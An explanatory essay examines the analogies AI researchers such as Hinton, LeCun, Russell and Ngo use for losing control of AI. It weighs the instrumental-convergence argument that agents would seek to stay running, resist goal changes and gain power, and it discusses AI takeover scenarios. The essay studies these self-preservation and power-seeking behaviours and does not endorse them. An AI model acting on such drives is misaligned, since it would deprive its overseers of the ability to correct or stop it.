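# Tiger cubs, mothers and babies, and less intelligent species: the comparisons AI researchers use to explain loss of control

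## What are the comparisons, and what is an analogy supposed to show?

Researchers who warn that people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) often explain the danger with comparisons to animals and families. Three comparisons recur, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton uses all of them. The first is that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, so people should not count on controlling machines more intelligent than they are. The second likens people today to the owner of a tiger cub, which is endearing while small but may kill its owner once grown. The third is hopeful. A baby gets its far more intelligent mother to act for its good, and perhaps people could be in the baby's position with AI.

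Hinton studies neural networks, which are programs built from many simple units whose connections have numerical strengths. Developers train such a program rather than writing its skills in by hand. They adjust the connection strengths step by step so that its outputs score better on a chosen measure. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the basic measure is how well it predicts the next word of a text. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on these networks. He left Google in May 2023 after a decade there. Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, recorded his reasons: at 75 he found technical work harder, he thought his praise of Google would be more credible from outside, and he had noticed that he censored himself as an employee.

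He had also changed his mind. He told Lazarus that for 49 of his 50 years in the field, he had believed brains were better than the "wimpy" imitations he and his colleagues were building. PaLM, a Google language model, shook that belief because it could explain why a joke was funny. His last research at Google also counted against it. *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (Rothman, 2023) describes how Hinton was trying to make chips that would store a network's connection strengths in the hardware itself, as a brain does. Such a machine might run on thirty watts, while existing ones draw a megawatt. But nobody could copy what it had learned onto another machine, so its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed.

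Digital networks have no such limit. Their connection strengths are lists of numbers that any suitable computer can load, so thousands of copies can each learn something different and then pool the results. In a remark quoted by Fortune (2023), Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. At a conference that month, he added that the models have far fewer connections than a human brain but know about a thousand times as much as a person, according to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. In an interview that Technology Times reprinted from *The Guardian*, he said he had once thought machines would need another 30 to 50 years to outthink people. He told Lazarus it would take maybe twenty years, maybe five. *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (Magdaleno, 2026) reports that in October 2026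 he thought it much more than possible that the next decade would bring systems far better than people at practically any intellectual task.

A system like that would be a superintelligence, an AI that outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or redirect AI systems whose actions decide important outcomes. It need not involve violence, since a population that lived comfortably under systems it could not overrule would also have lost control. Alignment means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend or value. It differs from control, because an aligned system might do no harm even if nobody could stop it, and people might be able to keep a misaligned one from doing much harm while they can still switch it off. The worry is about systems that are misaligned and that people cannot control.

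### The subgoal argument

Copying and pooled learning affect how capable AI may become, but they give no reason to expect that a capable AI would take anything away from anyone. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and ran AI research at Meta, raised this objection with Rothman, saying that the wish to dominate comes from testosterone and has nothing to do with intelligence.

Hinton's case can do without any such wish. It rests on subgoals, which are goals that an agent adopts because they help it to reach another. (An agent, here, is an AI system that acts in the world in pursuit of a goal, where a plain chatbot only answers questions.) The argument goes roughly like this:

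1. People will let AI agents choose their own subgoals, because an agent that needs instructions for every step is of little use.

2. Some subgoals help with almost any task. An agent that someone has switched off finishes nothing, so staying in operation helps. More money, computing power or access to other systems usually helps as well.

3. An agent that plans well will therefore tend to adopt these subgoals whatever its task, even though nobody asked it to.

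4. People who want to stop or correct the agent stand in the way of both subgoals, and a much more intelligent agent may find a way round them.

Hinton named the same two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to Playtech's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că relația omenirii cu AI-ul superinteligent va semăna*. In the Lazarus interview, he gave the everyday example of a baby in a high chair who drops a spoon, watches his mother pick it up, and drops it again. The baby is learning to control her, because control makes everything else easier to get.

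The idea, which specialists call instrumental convergence, is older than Hinton's warnings. Its best-known statements come from Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version of the point about survival: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A less obvious candidate on Tarsney's list is keeping one's goals from being changed. An agent whose goal is to make paperclips can expect fewer paperclips if somebody changes that goal, so it has a reason to resist. This matters for loss of control because correcting a system often means changing its goals.

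Tarsney states the argument mathematically. Let *u* be a scale that rates outcomes by how well they serve the agent's final goal, and let *u(t)* be the best score the agent can expect from situation *t* if it chooses well from there on. In the simplest case, situation A leaves open every course of action that situation B does, and some others. Then *u(A)* is at least as high as *u(B)*, because an agent in A can always take the best course available in B. This holds for every scale *u*, so an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants can still say that it loses nothing by being in A rather than B.

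But most real choices open some options and close others, so how they rank depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no general notion of power can rank every pair of options an agent might face, and concludes that the argument contains some truth but may predict little. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, where the argument gives firmer predictions. It is therefore a poor guide to how less capable systems will behave, but a better one for the superintelligence Hinton has in mind.

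Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes step 3. The claim that an agent will pursue power is stronger than the claim that power would be useful to it, and the claim that it will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger still. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He thinks language models may have similar scruples. When he gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is thin evidence, since a model's answer to a question may differ from what it does as an agent with a task to finish. But Thorstad's argument doesn't depend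 on this example. How far an agent goes for power depends on what else it values, which brings us back to the problem of alignment.

Even the subgoal of survival is in dispute. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow finds that agents with unknown goals lean towards preserving their desires and towards choices that leave more choices later. He does not find a lean towards self-preservation, and would give no better than even odds on it. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reports this result while defending a version of the subgoal argument, concedes that knowing which way agents lean, but not how strongly, yields "an incentive, not a prediction". That seems right. The argument gives a reason to check for power-seeking in any capable agent, but does not establish how much of it anyone will find.

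Hinton has a second argument for the same worry, which doesn't require the machines to plan. He told Lazarus that if several advanced AIs existed and some made more copies of themselves than others, the best copiers would crowd out the rest, as a more infectious strain of a virus does. Being nice to people might not help an AI multiply. The argument depends on AIs being able to copy themselves freely and on the people who run the computers failing to stop them.

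### How an analogy supports a conclusion

The subgoal argument doesn't use the tiger comparison. Hinton thinks people use comparisons anyway because, as he told Rothman, "we're analogy machines, with a little bit of reasoning built on top". In his view, the reasoning is there to catch the analogies that give wrong answers. Philosophers have considered how to catch them.

An analogy has a source, the familiar case, and a target, the case that somebody hopes to understand through it. In Hinton's comparisons, the source is a tiger cub, or a mother and her baby, and the target is AI. The two need not look alike, but they must share a system of relations, as Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy*. That shared system leads people to draw further conclusions about one from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the basic form of the argument: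 the source resembles the target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target probably, or at least plausibly, has that feature too.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse set such arguments out in a table with a column for each case, and sorted the entries under three headings that go back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy is the list of known similarities, and the negative analogy is the list of known differences. The neutral analogy lists what is true of the source but not yet known to be true or false of the target, and the conclusion always comes from this list. In 1785, Thomas Reid argued in this way for life on other planets. The positive analogy was that they circle the sun as the Earth does, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. Life belonged to the neutral analogy, and Reid thought it "not unreasonable" to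 infer that the other planets have it too.

Reid's list was accurate but gave his conclusion little support, because many similarities have no bearing on the question. Hesse therefore asked for a causal link within the source between the shared features and the feature that the argument carries over. In 1934, for example, a researcher named Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds and saw that one of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S. Only morphine was known to do that. He guessed that meperidine might also dull pain as morphine does, and tests on animals and then on people proved him right. This one similarity supported his conclusion better than Reid's whole list supported Reid's, because it was a sign that the two drugs acted on the body in the same way.

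Under Hesse's other main condition, an analogy fails if the target is known to lack whatever produces the result in the source. A difference that may block the conclusion in this way is called a disanalogy, and most disputes over Hinton's comparisons are about disanalogies. An AI's lack of fur or claws hardly matters, but it might matter a great deal that a tiger's hunting behaviour comes from evolution while an AI's behaviour comes from training on text and tasks.

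### Three things a comparison can do

The same analogy can be good for one purpose and useless for another. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* distinguishes the didactic use of an analogy, giving a simple and evocative image of something complex, from using it to suggest that something might be possible and from using it to argue that something is so. A slightly different division works better for Hinton's comparisons, because one of them is meant to do more than suggest a possibility.

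A comparison may serve only to make a conclusion vivid. The listener already has reasons for the conclusion, or will hear them separately, and the image helps the listener absorb them. If the image turns out to be a poor likeness, those reasons are no weaker.

An analogy may instead support the conclusion by similarity, as Schaumann's mice did. The argument then depends on how alike the cases are, and every relevant difference between them weakens it. Hinton uses the rarity claim this way when he asks an audience how many cases they can name of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. He is inviting them to generalise from the cases they know to one that nobody has seen.

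An analogy may also prove that something is possible. One real case is enough to refute "this never happens", however unusual the case is. Hinton uses the mother and baby in this way. If a baby does control its mother, that proves only that a less intelligent being can control a more intelligent one. Whether anybody could arrange the same thing between people and a machine depends on how similar the two cases are, so we also have to ask what makes the mother respond.

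Hinton claimed less for the tiger cub than is claimed for any of the other comparisons, at least when he first used it on American television. "The best way to understand it emotionally", he said in the interview that CBS News reports in *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans*, is that we are like somebody with a really cute tiger cub. The word "emotionally" shows that the comparison is a vivid image. He did not offer the growth of tigers as evidence about AI or base his odds on it. In the same interview he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10 to 20 per cent and, as Nolan notes in *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, called the figure a "wild guess". His reasons lie in the subgoal argument, so showing that AI systems are unlike tigers does not answer him, and someone who has heard only about the tiger has heard no reason to expect a takeover.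 Listeners may not separate the image from the argument, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people talk about AI, cites research in which the choice of metaphor influenced which policies people preferred.

Hinton introduced the comparisons over about two years. In May 2023, the week he left Google, he told CNN that there were "very few examples" of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent, as Korn reported in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*. In the Lazarus interview that same week, he gave the mother and baby as the only exception he knew. He added the tiger cub in April 2025. That August, in Las Vegas, he drew on the mother and baby to propose that developers give AI "maternal instincts", a built-in concern for people that a superintelligence would not want to remove. He was still using the comparisons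 in 2026. When he asked about examples in an interview that *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* quotes, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz answered "Zero". At the Starmus science festival in Tenerife on 20 October, Hinton went from the tiger cub to the mother and baby in a single talk. He said there that getting rid of the tiger was not an option because AI offers too many benefits.

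## How often does a less intelligent being control a more intelligent one?

The claim that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones is a generalisation from experience, so its wording matters, and Hinton's wording varied within a single week of May 2023. On Monday he told Lazarus there was one exception, the mother and baby. On Tuesday he told CNN, in an interview reported by Korn, that there were "very few" examples. In an interview by Alex Hern that *The Guardian* published on Friday, he said he did not know any, "at least, not since Biden got elected". The blogger 원시 (2026) reprints the *Guardian* interview in *Geoffrey Hinton 인공지능의 선구자,제프리 힌튼은 왜 인공지능을 두려워하는가?*

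In later interviews, Geoffrey Hinton mostly gives one example, a baby controlling its mother. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded on 6 December 2024, he said that there "aren't many examples" and that this was the "only good example". He told the BBC much the same later that month. By August 2025 he was presenting the relationship as something for developers to copy, calling the mother and baby "the only model we have" in a remark quoted in Harrison Dupré's *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*.

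Claims that there are "few", "one" or "no" examples of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one need different evidence. A single good counterexample refutes "none". "One" holds only if every other candidate fails, and it leaves open what is special about the exception. "Few" is the safest claim, but it means little without the total number of cases. Even Hinton's joke about Biden points to a problem with "none", since an elected leader who is less clever than many of the people he governs is a counterexample, and there have been many such leaders.

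Hinton narrowed the question in his 2026 interview with Alex Kantrowitz, asking for cases where "a much smarter thing is controlled by a much less smart thing", according to *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*. The word "much" excludes the mother and baby, because Hinton had told both Lazarus and the Nobel interviewer that those two do not differ much in intelligence. Kantrowitz could therefore answer "Zero" in 2026 without contradicting the "one" of 2023. This version is also the most relevant to superintelligence. In the *Guardian* interview, Hinton asked readers to imagine something as far above people in intelligence as people are above a frog.

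### The claim as an argument

Hinton usually leaves the listener to draw the conclusion. Written out, the argument is something like this:

1. Where one being is much more intelligent than another, the less intelligent one almost never controls the more intelligent one.

2. A superintelligence would be much more intelligent than people.

3. The relation between people and a superintelligence would resemble the known cases in whatever respects decide who controls whom.

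Conclusion: people would probably not control a superintelligence.

The argument is inductive, so its conclusion could be false even if all its premises are true. It also works only if "intelligent" and "control" mean the same thing throughout.

David Krakauer, an evolutionary theorist who heads the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, objects to the word "intelligent" in Hinton's claim. When Leslie (2023) put the claim to him in *FLASHPOINTS #12*, he replied that Hinton had not defined his terms and that ranking a language model above a person was a category error. He said a car is not a faster runner than you, because it is faster on a flat surface but can't climb stairs. Nobody calls a calculator a better mathematician than Henri Poincaré just because it multiplies faster. For Krakauer, intelligence means doing the most with the least, whereas language models do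 a great deal with an enormous amount of data.

This is a fair complaint about any single scale of intelligence, but it weakens premise 2 less than Krakauer supposed. The tasks at which a superintelligence would outperform people include planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. If a machine is better than its overseers at each of these, it hardly matters whether the skills add up to one thing called intelligence. Krakauer's picture of the technology is also out of date. In 2023 he described language models as giant libraries that were so far about as dangerous as junk mail. *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* mentions the models' recent solutions, which no library could have supplied, to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

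The complaint is stronger against premise 1. A person is so much more intelligent than a frog that almost any measure would show it, but the choice of measure matters a great deal when we compare a president with a civil servant, or a mother with a baby who is learning its first language.

"Control" is harder to define. Controlling another being means deciding what it does across many situations, even if it resists, while influencing it only means changing what it does. Reports of Hinton's one exception, the mother and baby, don't clearly distinguish the two. Fortune describes the mother as "falling under the sway" of her baby, and according to Magdaleno, Hinton said in October 2026 that a baby's crying can determine how its mother behaves. Either phrase could describe strong influence rather than control.

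The conclusion has a different problem, which is that keeping an AI safe may not require full control. Being able to stop or correct it may be enough. A guard can keep a brilliant prisoner in a cell without controlling what the prisoner thinks or writes there. Less intelligent beings stop more intelligent ones fairly often, as a bear can stop a hiker, but a list of cases of full control leaves these cases out.

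Hinton has since made a narrower claim that avoids some of these problems. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2026, he said he did not believe people could keep control "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape", as Egan (2026) reports in *Godfather of AI*. That is nearly true by definition, since nobody can count on outthinking something that thinks better. But it rules out only one way of keeping control. Locks, off switches and the system's own aims don't require people to outthink the system, at least until it finds a way round them.

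An obvious objection to premise 3 is that people will have built the superintelligence, whereas frogs did not build people. In the Nobel interview, Hinton answered this by pointing out that nobody programs the structure a neural network ends up with after training. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that building a thing guarantees control of it. But the builders are still in a different position from the frogs, because they choose the data, the measure of success and when to release the system.

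### The proposed counterexamples

Critics have offered several cases in which a less intelligent being seems to control a more intelligent one. For each case, we need to ask whether the less intelligent being has control or only influence, and how large the gap in intelligence is.

In 2023, when Lazarus could not think of a less intelligent being that controls a more intelligent one, Hinton himself raised Covid as a possible example but rejected it. He said that Covid isn't intelligent, that "it's not making decisions about what should happen", and that it was "not in charge". Rachel Withers disagreed in a January 2025 letter to *The Guardian* (Withers and Burt, 2025). She argued that non-human things, many of them "seemingly pretty dumb", regulate human behaviour all the time, and gave coronaviruses as an example.

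A virus has no intelligence at all, so the gap here is as wide as possible. But Covid influenced people's decisions without making them. Governments decided whether to close schools and borders, made different choices in different countries, and later reversed them. Hinton's reply therefore works, but it makes the rarity of such cases partly a matter of definition. If being in charge means making decisions about what should happen, a thing without a mind can never be in charge of anything. Withers's example also points to a danger that the rarity claim doesn't cover. For a long time people could not stop the virus, although it controlled nobody, and an AI could likewise escape human control without ruling over people.

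**Some parasites change their host's behaviour.** The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* infects carpenter ants. An infected ant leaves its nest, climbs a plant, clamps its jaws on a leaf or twig and dies there. The fungus then grows out of the ant's body and sheds spores on the ground below. The single-celled parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* reproduces sexually only in cats, and infected rats and mice become less afraid of the smell of cats.

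The ant cannot resist, so this case is closer to control than Covid is. But the fungus produces one fixed sequence of behaviour and could not get the ant to do anything else if circumstances changed, so this is extreme influence rather than control. The gap in intelligence is also smaller than it sounds, because the fungus has no brain but the ant's is tiny. In people, whose brains are far larger, rabies can cause agitation and aggression, but researchers still dispute whether *Toxoplasma* noticeably affects behaviour.

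Parasites are still the most instructive non-human case, because they show that intelligence does not protect a host from something that acts on its nervous system from inside. Developers have similar access to an AI, since they can change its connection strengths directly. But natural selection adapted the fungus to the ant over millions of years, while developers often cannot predict how a change to a network will affect its behavior.

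Pets influence their more intelligent owners but don't control them. A cat can get its owner out of bed at five in the morning, but the owner decides what the cat eats, whether it goes outside, whether it has kittens and when the vet puts it down. The cat gets its way only on a few matters where the owner doesn't mind giving in. People who hope that a superintelligence would keep us as well as we keep our pets are therefore describing a future in which humans are comfortable but have lost control.

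George Burt, who wrote the other letter, proposed that slavery and political oppression "fit the bill". He added that any difference in intelligence between oppressors and oppressed has no bearing on how well oppression works. Slavery was clearly control rather than just influence, because slaveholders decided where people lived, what work they did and whether they kept their children, and used violence against those who resisted.

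The gap in intelligence, however, is small. Enslaved people as a group were as intelligent as the people who enslaved them, so the counterexamples are individuals who were cleverer than their masters, of whom there must have been a great many. Hugh Auld, in whose Baltimore household the young Frederick Douglass was enslaved, stopped his wife from teaching the boy to read because he thought learning would make him unfit for slavery. Douglass learned anyway, escaped in 1838 and became one of the great American writers and orators of the century.

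Burt's examples refute the claim that a less intelligent being never controls a more intelligent one. They also show that weapons, law, greater numbers, and keeping the other side ignorant can substitute for superior intelligence. They don't show how well any of these would work against an opponent with a much larger advantage, and Auld failed to keep even one determined boy ignorant.

Yann LeCun's counterexample is that political, business and military leaders have staff who are often smarter than they are, "individually or collectively". He made the point in a post quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Meta's Head of AI Has Some Interesting Beliefs About Dominance and Submission*, and asked why anyone would feel threatened by leading machines that are smarter still.

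A leader has limited control over staff. This control covers many situations and holds against some resistance, because the leader can dismiss people and courts or police will back the decision. But staff can resign or mislead a boss who doesn't understand their work. The gap in intelligence between a minister and a clever adviser is also modest, much like that between two educated people.

LeCun's word "collectively" makes the comparison stronger. A president knows far less than the officials in a government know between them, yet can still give them orders. It is common for a less knowledgeable person to control a far more capable group in this way. But the arrangement's stability depends on the staff being many separate people. They have different interests, they need their salaries, and most of them will not join a plot because they expect others to report it. A superintelligence that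 ran as thousands of copies with the same aims might not give its leader this protection. Even human staff sometimes take over, as in military coups.

LeCun has no doubt that machines will surpass people in every domain that people can handle, The Decoder reports, so he cannot answer this by saying that they will be only slightly cleverer than us. He argues instead that developers will design AI to be like a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member." He also argues that a drive to dominate is separate from intelligence, but that claim is about an AI's motives, while the staff comparison is about whether people could stay in charge. The comparison is hardly necessary if developers can reliably build such a system, and it gives little reassurance if they cannot. Human staff obey because of wages, laws and a shared human nature that a machine might lack.

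Masters and leaders can clearly control people more intelligent than themselves, but in those cases the gap in intelligence is small or the more intelligent side is made up of many separate people. Viruses and pets are far less intelligent than humans, and they only influence us. This pattern supports the 2026 version of Hinton's claim, which includes the word "much", better than it supports the earlier versions.

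But in every example with a large gap in intelligence, the less intelligent party could not have planned to control the other. People facing a superintelligence would have some idea of what was at stake, time to prepare, and the ability to make laws and build safeguards. Nobody knows whether that would be enough, and the failures of creatures that never tried to take control are poor evidence either way.

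### What the count can tell us

Less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones, but this is evidence about intelligence only if the reverse is much more common. Among wild animals, it isn't. Ravens don't control pigeons, and chimpanzees don't control tortoises, despite being more intelligent. Predators kill their prey without directing what it does. Some ants herd aphids for the sugary liquid the aphids produce, but one species rarely controls another, whichever is more intelligent, and most of the clear cases involve people.

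Hinton's own examples all involve people too. Besides the frog example from 2023, he said at the Starmus festival in October 2026 that people give chickens no rights because people think themselves more intelligent, and that rats will never understand prime numbers. The overlap matters because ten observations count as ten pieces of evidence only if they are independent of one another.

A rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century shows how much difference it makes. Let *p* be the unknown share of cases in which the less intelligent party has control, and suppose that before looking at any of them we treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. We then look at *n* independent cases and find control in *k* of them. Laplace's rule gives the probability of control in the next case as

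(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If the true share is *p*, the chance of finding no control in *n* cases (*k* = 0) is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so values of *p* near zero become more credible as *n* grows. The average of *p*, weighted by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is the integral of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ from 0 to 1 divided by the integral of (1 − *p*)ⁿ over the same range. These integrals are 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) and 1/(*n* + 1), so the average is 1/(*n* + 2).

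Frogs, chickens, rats, cows, horses, dogs, crows, octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees don't control people. If these are ten independent trials, the rule gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8 per cent, for the next case. But all ten involve people, and whatever gives people power over cows (tools, language, numbers or something else) probably also explains much of their power over horses and chickens. If human power over animals is a single case, *n* is 1 and the rule gives 1/3, which is four times as high, from the same facts.

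Other ways of counting move it further.

| What we count | Cases (*n*) | Less intelligent or less capable party in control (*k*) | Probability for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cases, because nobody has yet faced a superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Human power over animals as one case | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Ten animals as independent cases | 10 | 0 | 1/12 |
| The same ten, with the mother and baby added as a case of control | 11 | 1 | 2/13 |
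| Ten machines that beat people at their own task, all under human control | 10 | 10 | 11/12 |

The last row is based on the view of Krakauer, who told Leslie that AI is a tool and that the right precedents are firearms, land mines and nuclear weapons. People control many tools that outperform them at something, such as calculators and chess programs. Hinton puts AI in a different class, telling Kantrowitz that machines can be "other beings like us", according to Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. Statisticians call this a reference-class problem because the probability depends on which class a new case belongs to, and we can't determine the right class by counting. Neither class fits a superintelligent agent well, because people would have made it, like a tool, but it would pursue goals, like an animal.

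One of Hinton's own estimates matches the first row. In 2023, Lazarus pressed him for the chance that AI would wipe out billions of people. Hinton replied that if you have two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, you should say 50 per cent. He credited the idea to Blaise Pascal, but Laplace's rule also gives 50 per cent when there have been no trials. In the Nobel Prize interview he said that people have "never been in that situation before", which, taken literally, means that *n* is zero. But the figure depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. AI might kill everyone, it might take over and leave people alive, or people might stay in charge, and these three outcomes cannot all have a probability of one half.

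So neither 1/12 nor 1/3 is a forecast for AI. Both figures depend on treating people and a superintelligence as another pair of the same kind as people and cows, which is premise 3 and which critics deny. They also leave out almost everything known about AI, including that developers can test and retrain a system before releasing it and that a system could copy itself.

Laplace knew this weakness of his rule. Once you know how something works, the number of times it has happened adds very little. When Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise, taking recorded history to be 5,000 years long, he got odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. He then remarked that anyone who understood why one day follows another would put the odds far higher.

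Hinton doesn't derive his own odds from the count either. In an interview that Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* reported in October 2026, he said he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious. If someone told you a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, he said, you would not get on it.

Anyone who predicts that people will stay in charge of something far more intelligent than themselves should be able to explain what would keep them in charge, because such an arrangement has no clear precedent. Slaveholders relied on armed patrols and the law, and an employer can stop paying wages. LeCun proposes designing AI to be submissive, which raises the questions of how developers would do this and how they would check that they had succeeded. Hinton's claim that less intelligent beings rarely control more intelligent ones also needs an explanation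 of how intelligence turns into power. People had hands, language and one another long before they had cattle, so their control over cattle may not come from intelligence alone.

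## Do humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent?

Several AI researchers use people's power over animals to explain what more intelligent machines might do to people. The best-known version is the "gorilla problem", which Stuart Russell named in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The ancestors of gorillas and humans split about ten million years ago, and gorillas' survival now depends on what people decide. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, quotes Russell's question of whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. The Taipei Times (2024) retells the story and states the cause explicitly, saying that humans developed much bigger brains, which led to "effective world domination".

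The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo turned the comparison into an argument. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, warns that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth, and calls this the second species argument. He thinks there is a significant chance, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, that:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.

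2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.

3. Their goals will conflict with ours.

4. They will gain control of humanity's future.

Ngo supports the second claim by pointing out that many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour. For the third, he argues that human desires are too complex for developers' existing tools to convey. The third claim is easy to overlook in the gorilla story, but the argument depends on it because an aligned AI might not harm people.

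In a June 2025 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), Geoffrey Hinton said that anyone who wants to know what life is like "when you're not the apex intelligence" should "ask a chicken". Bartlett compared this to his French bulldog, who has no idea where his owner goes in the morning or why, and Hinton agreed that the gap between people and a more intelligent AI would be like that.

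Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who co-founded OpenAI, makes the comparison with animals in *Ilya the AI scientist shaping the world*, a *Guardian* film of November 2023 that draws on conversations from 2016 to 2019. He says that people have a lot of affection for animals, but when they want a highway between two cities, "we are not asking the animals for permission". He expects that, by default, AIs that act on their own behalf will treat people the same way.

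### Overpowering people and disregarding them

These comparisons suggest that an AI could either overpower humanity or disregard it. The AI would have to overcome people's resistance to overpower them, but it could disregard them just by pursuing something else and giving their interests no weight.

Nick Bostrom asked in 2015 why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had not flicked humanity's off switch, since they "certainly had reasons". AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* quotes his answer, which is that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would be much better at this than people.

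Sutskever's road builders don't fight the animals. In the same film, he says it's pretty likely that solar panels and data centres will cover the entire surface of the Earth. That would be a disaster for people even if no machine intended to harm them.

The chickens in Hinton's comparison live a third kind of life. People keep billions of them for meat and eggs and control nearly everything that happens to them. A superintelligence would probably have no such lasting use for us. Hinton told Bartlett that an AI that took over would need people to run the power stations only until it had designed better machines for the job.

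An AI would need a great deal of power either to overpower people or to disregard them. If animals could stop people from building a road, they would get a say in where it went. But the motives differ, and so do the remedies. A drive to dominate might lead an AI to overpower people, while indifference is enough for it to disregard them. Mountain gorillas were close to extinction in the 1980s, and Information Matters credits conservation with bringing their number back to around 1,000. They recovered because some people cared about them, but they still have no say in where their park ends.

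Magdaleno reports that in Tenerife in October 2026, after discussing chickens, Hinton asked whether intelligence should decide who has more rights, since humans may soon not be the most intelligent. The question is awkward for people who justify their treatment of animals on the grounds that humans are more intelligent.

### What explains human power

The gorilla problem seems worrying because intelligence appears to be why humans dominate other species. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. AI Impacts makes the same objection using elephants and moths. One wild species rarely controls another, even when it is more intelligent, so the explanation for human power must include something that humans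 have and chimpanzees lack.

Brain size alone doesn't explain when humans came to dominate other species. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, but they reached roughly their present size at least 200,000 years ago, while farming began only about 12,000 years ago and the steam engine is about 300 years old. Boudry and Friederich report that humans and their livestock now make up more than 96 per cent of the total weight of mammals. Nearly all of the growth in that share happened while brains stayed about the same size. Brain size also doesn't explain why Neanderthals, whose brains were as large as ours, died out.

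But the knowledge that each generation inherited did grow. People who lack the relevant knowledge can be surprisingly helpless. In 1861, the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills starved at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate a local fern, nardoo, without knowing how to prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich tells this story in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), which Carlsmith cites to support his remark that a human alone and without education would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

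In 2007, Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. On problems about space, quantities and causes, the children did no better than the chimpanzees. On problems that involved learning from others or working out their intentions, the children got about three-quarters right and the apes about a third. Scientific American reported that this contradicts the "general intelligence hypothesis", the idea that a bigger brain makes people cleverer overall, and supports the "cultural intelligence hypothesis", the idea that people have special social skills for exchanging information within groups. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children with the social tests, but that would not explain why the children did no better than the chimpanzees on the other tests.

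Cooperation matters as well as learning. An article from the Association for Psychological Science describes the work of Brian Hare, who studies how animals respond to helpful cues. Chimpanzees can learn what one cue means after enough repetition, but unlike human infants, they don't apply the lesson to similar cues. They are brilliant at deceiving and competing with one another, and according to the article, this is why a chimpanzee civilisation would quickly collapse.

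Intelligence still matters. In the late 1940s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home as if she were their child, and after years of teaching she could say about four words. She was surrounded by human culture but could not take it in. Neither intelligence nor culture alone explains human dominance. People have a particular kind of intelligence, suited to learning from others and working with them, that let them accumulate knowledge, which accounts for most of the power they have gained since.

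### What carries over to AI

On this account, a machine could be more intelligent than any single person and still not have the power over people that people have over gorillas. It would face whole societies, with their laboratories, armies and power stations. A brilliant person born 100,000 years ago had none of these and could not have built them in a lifetime.

But AI systems may be better than people at accumulating knowledge. Developers train a language model on much of the written record of human culture, and copies of the model can pool what they learn by averaging their connection strengths. Hinton told Bartlett that a sentence carries perhaps 100 bits of information and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second, while these networks exchange trillions. At 10 bits a second, a person would need more than 3,000 years to pass on a trillion connection strengths, even if each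 took only one bit. If shared knowledge gave people their power, an AI system's ability to accumulate it is a stronger reason for concern than a high score on an intelligence test.

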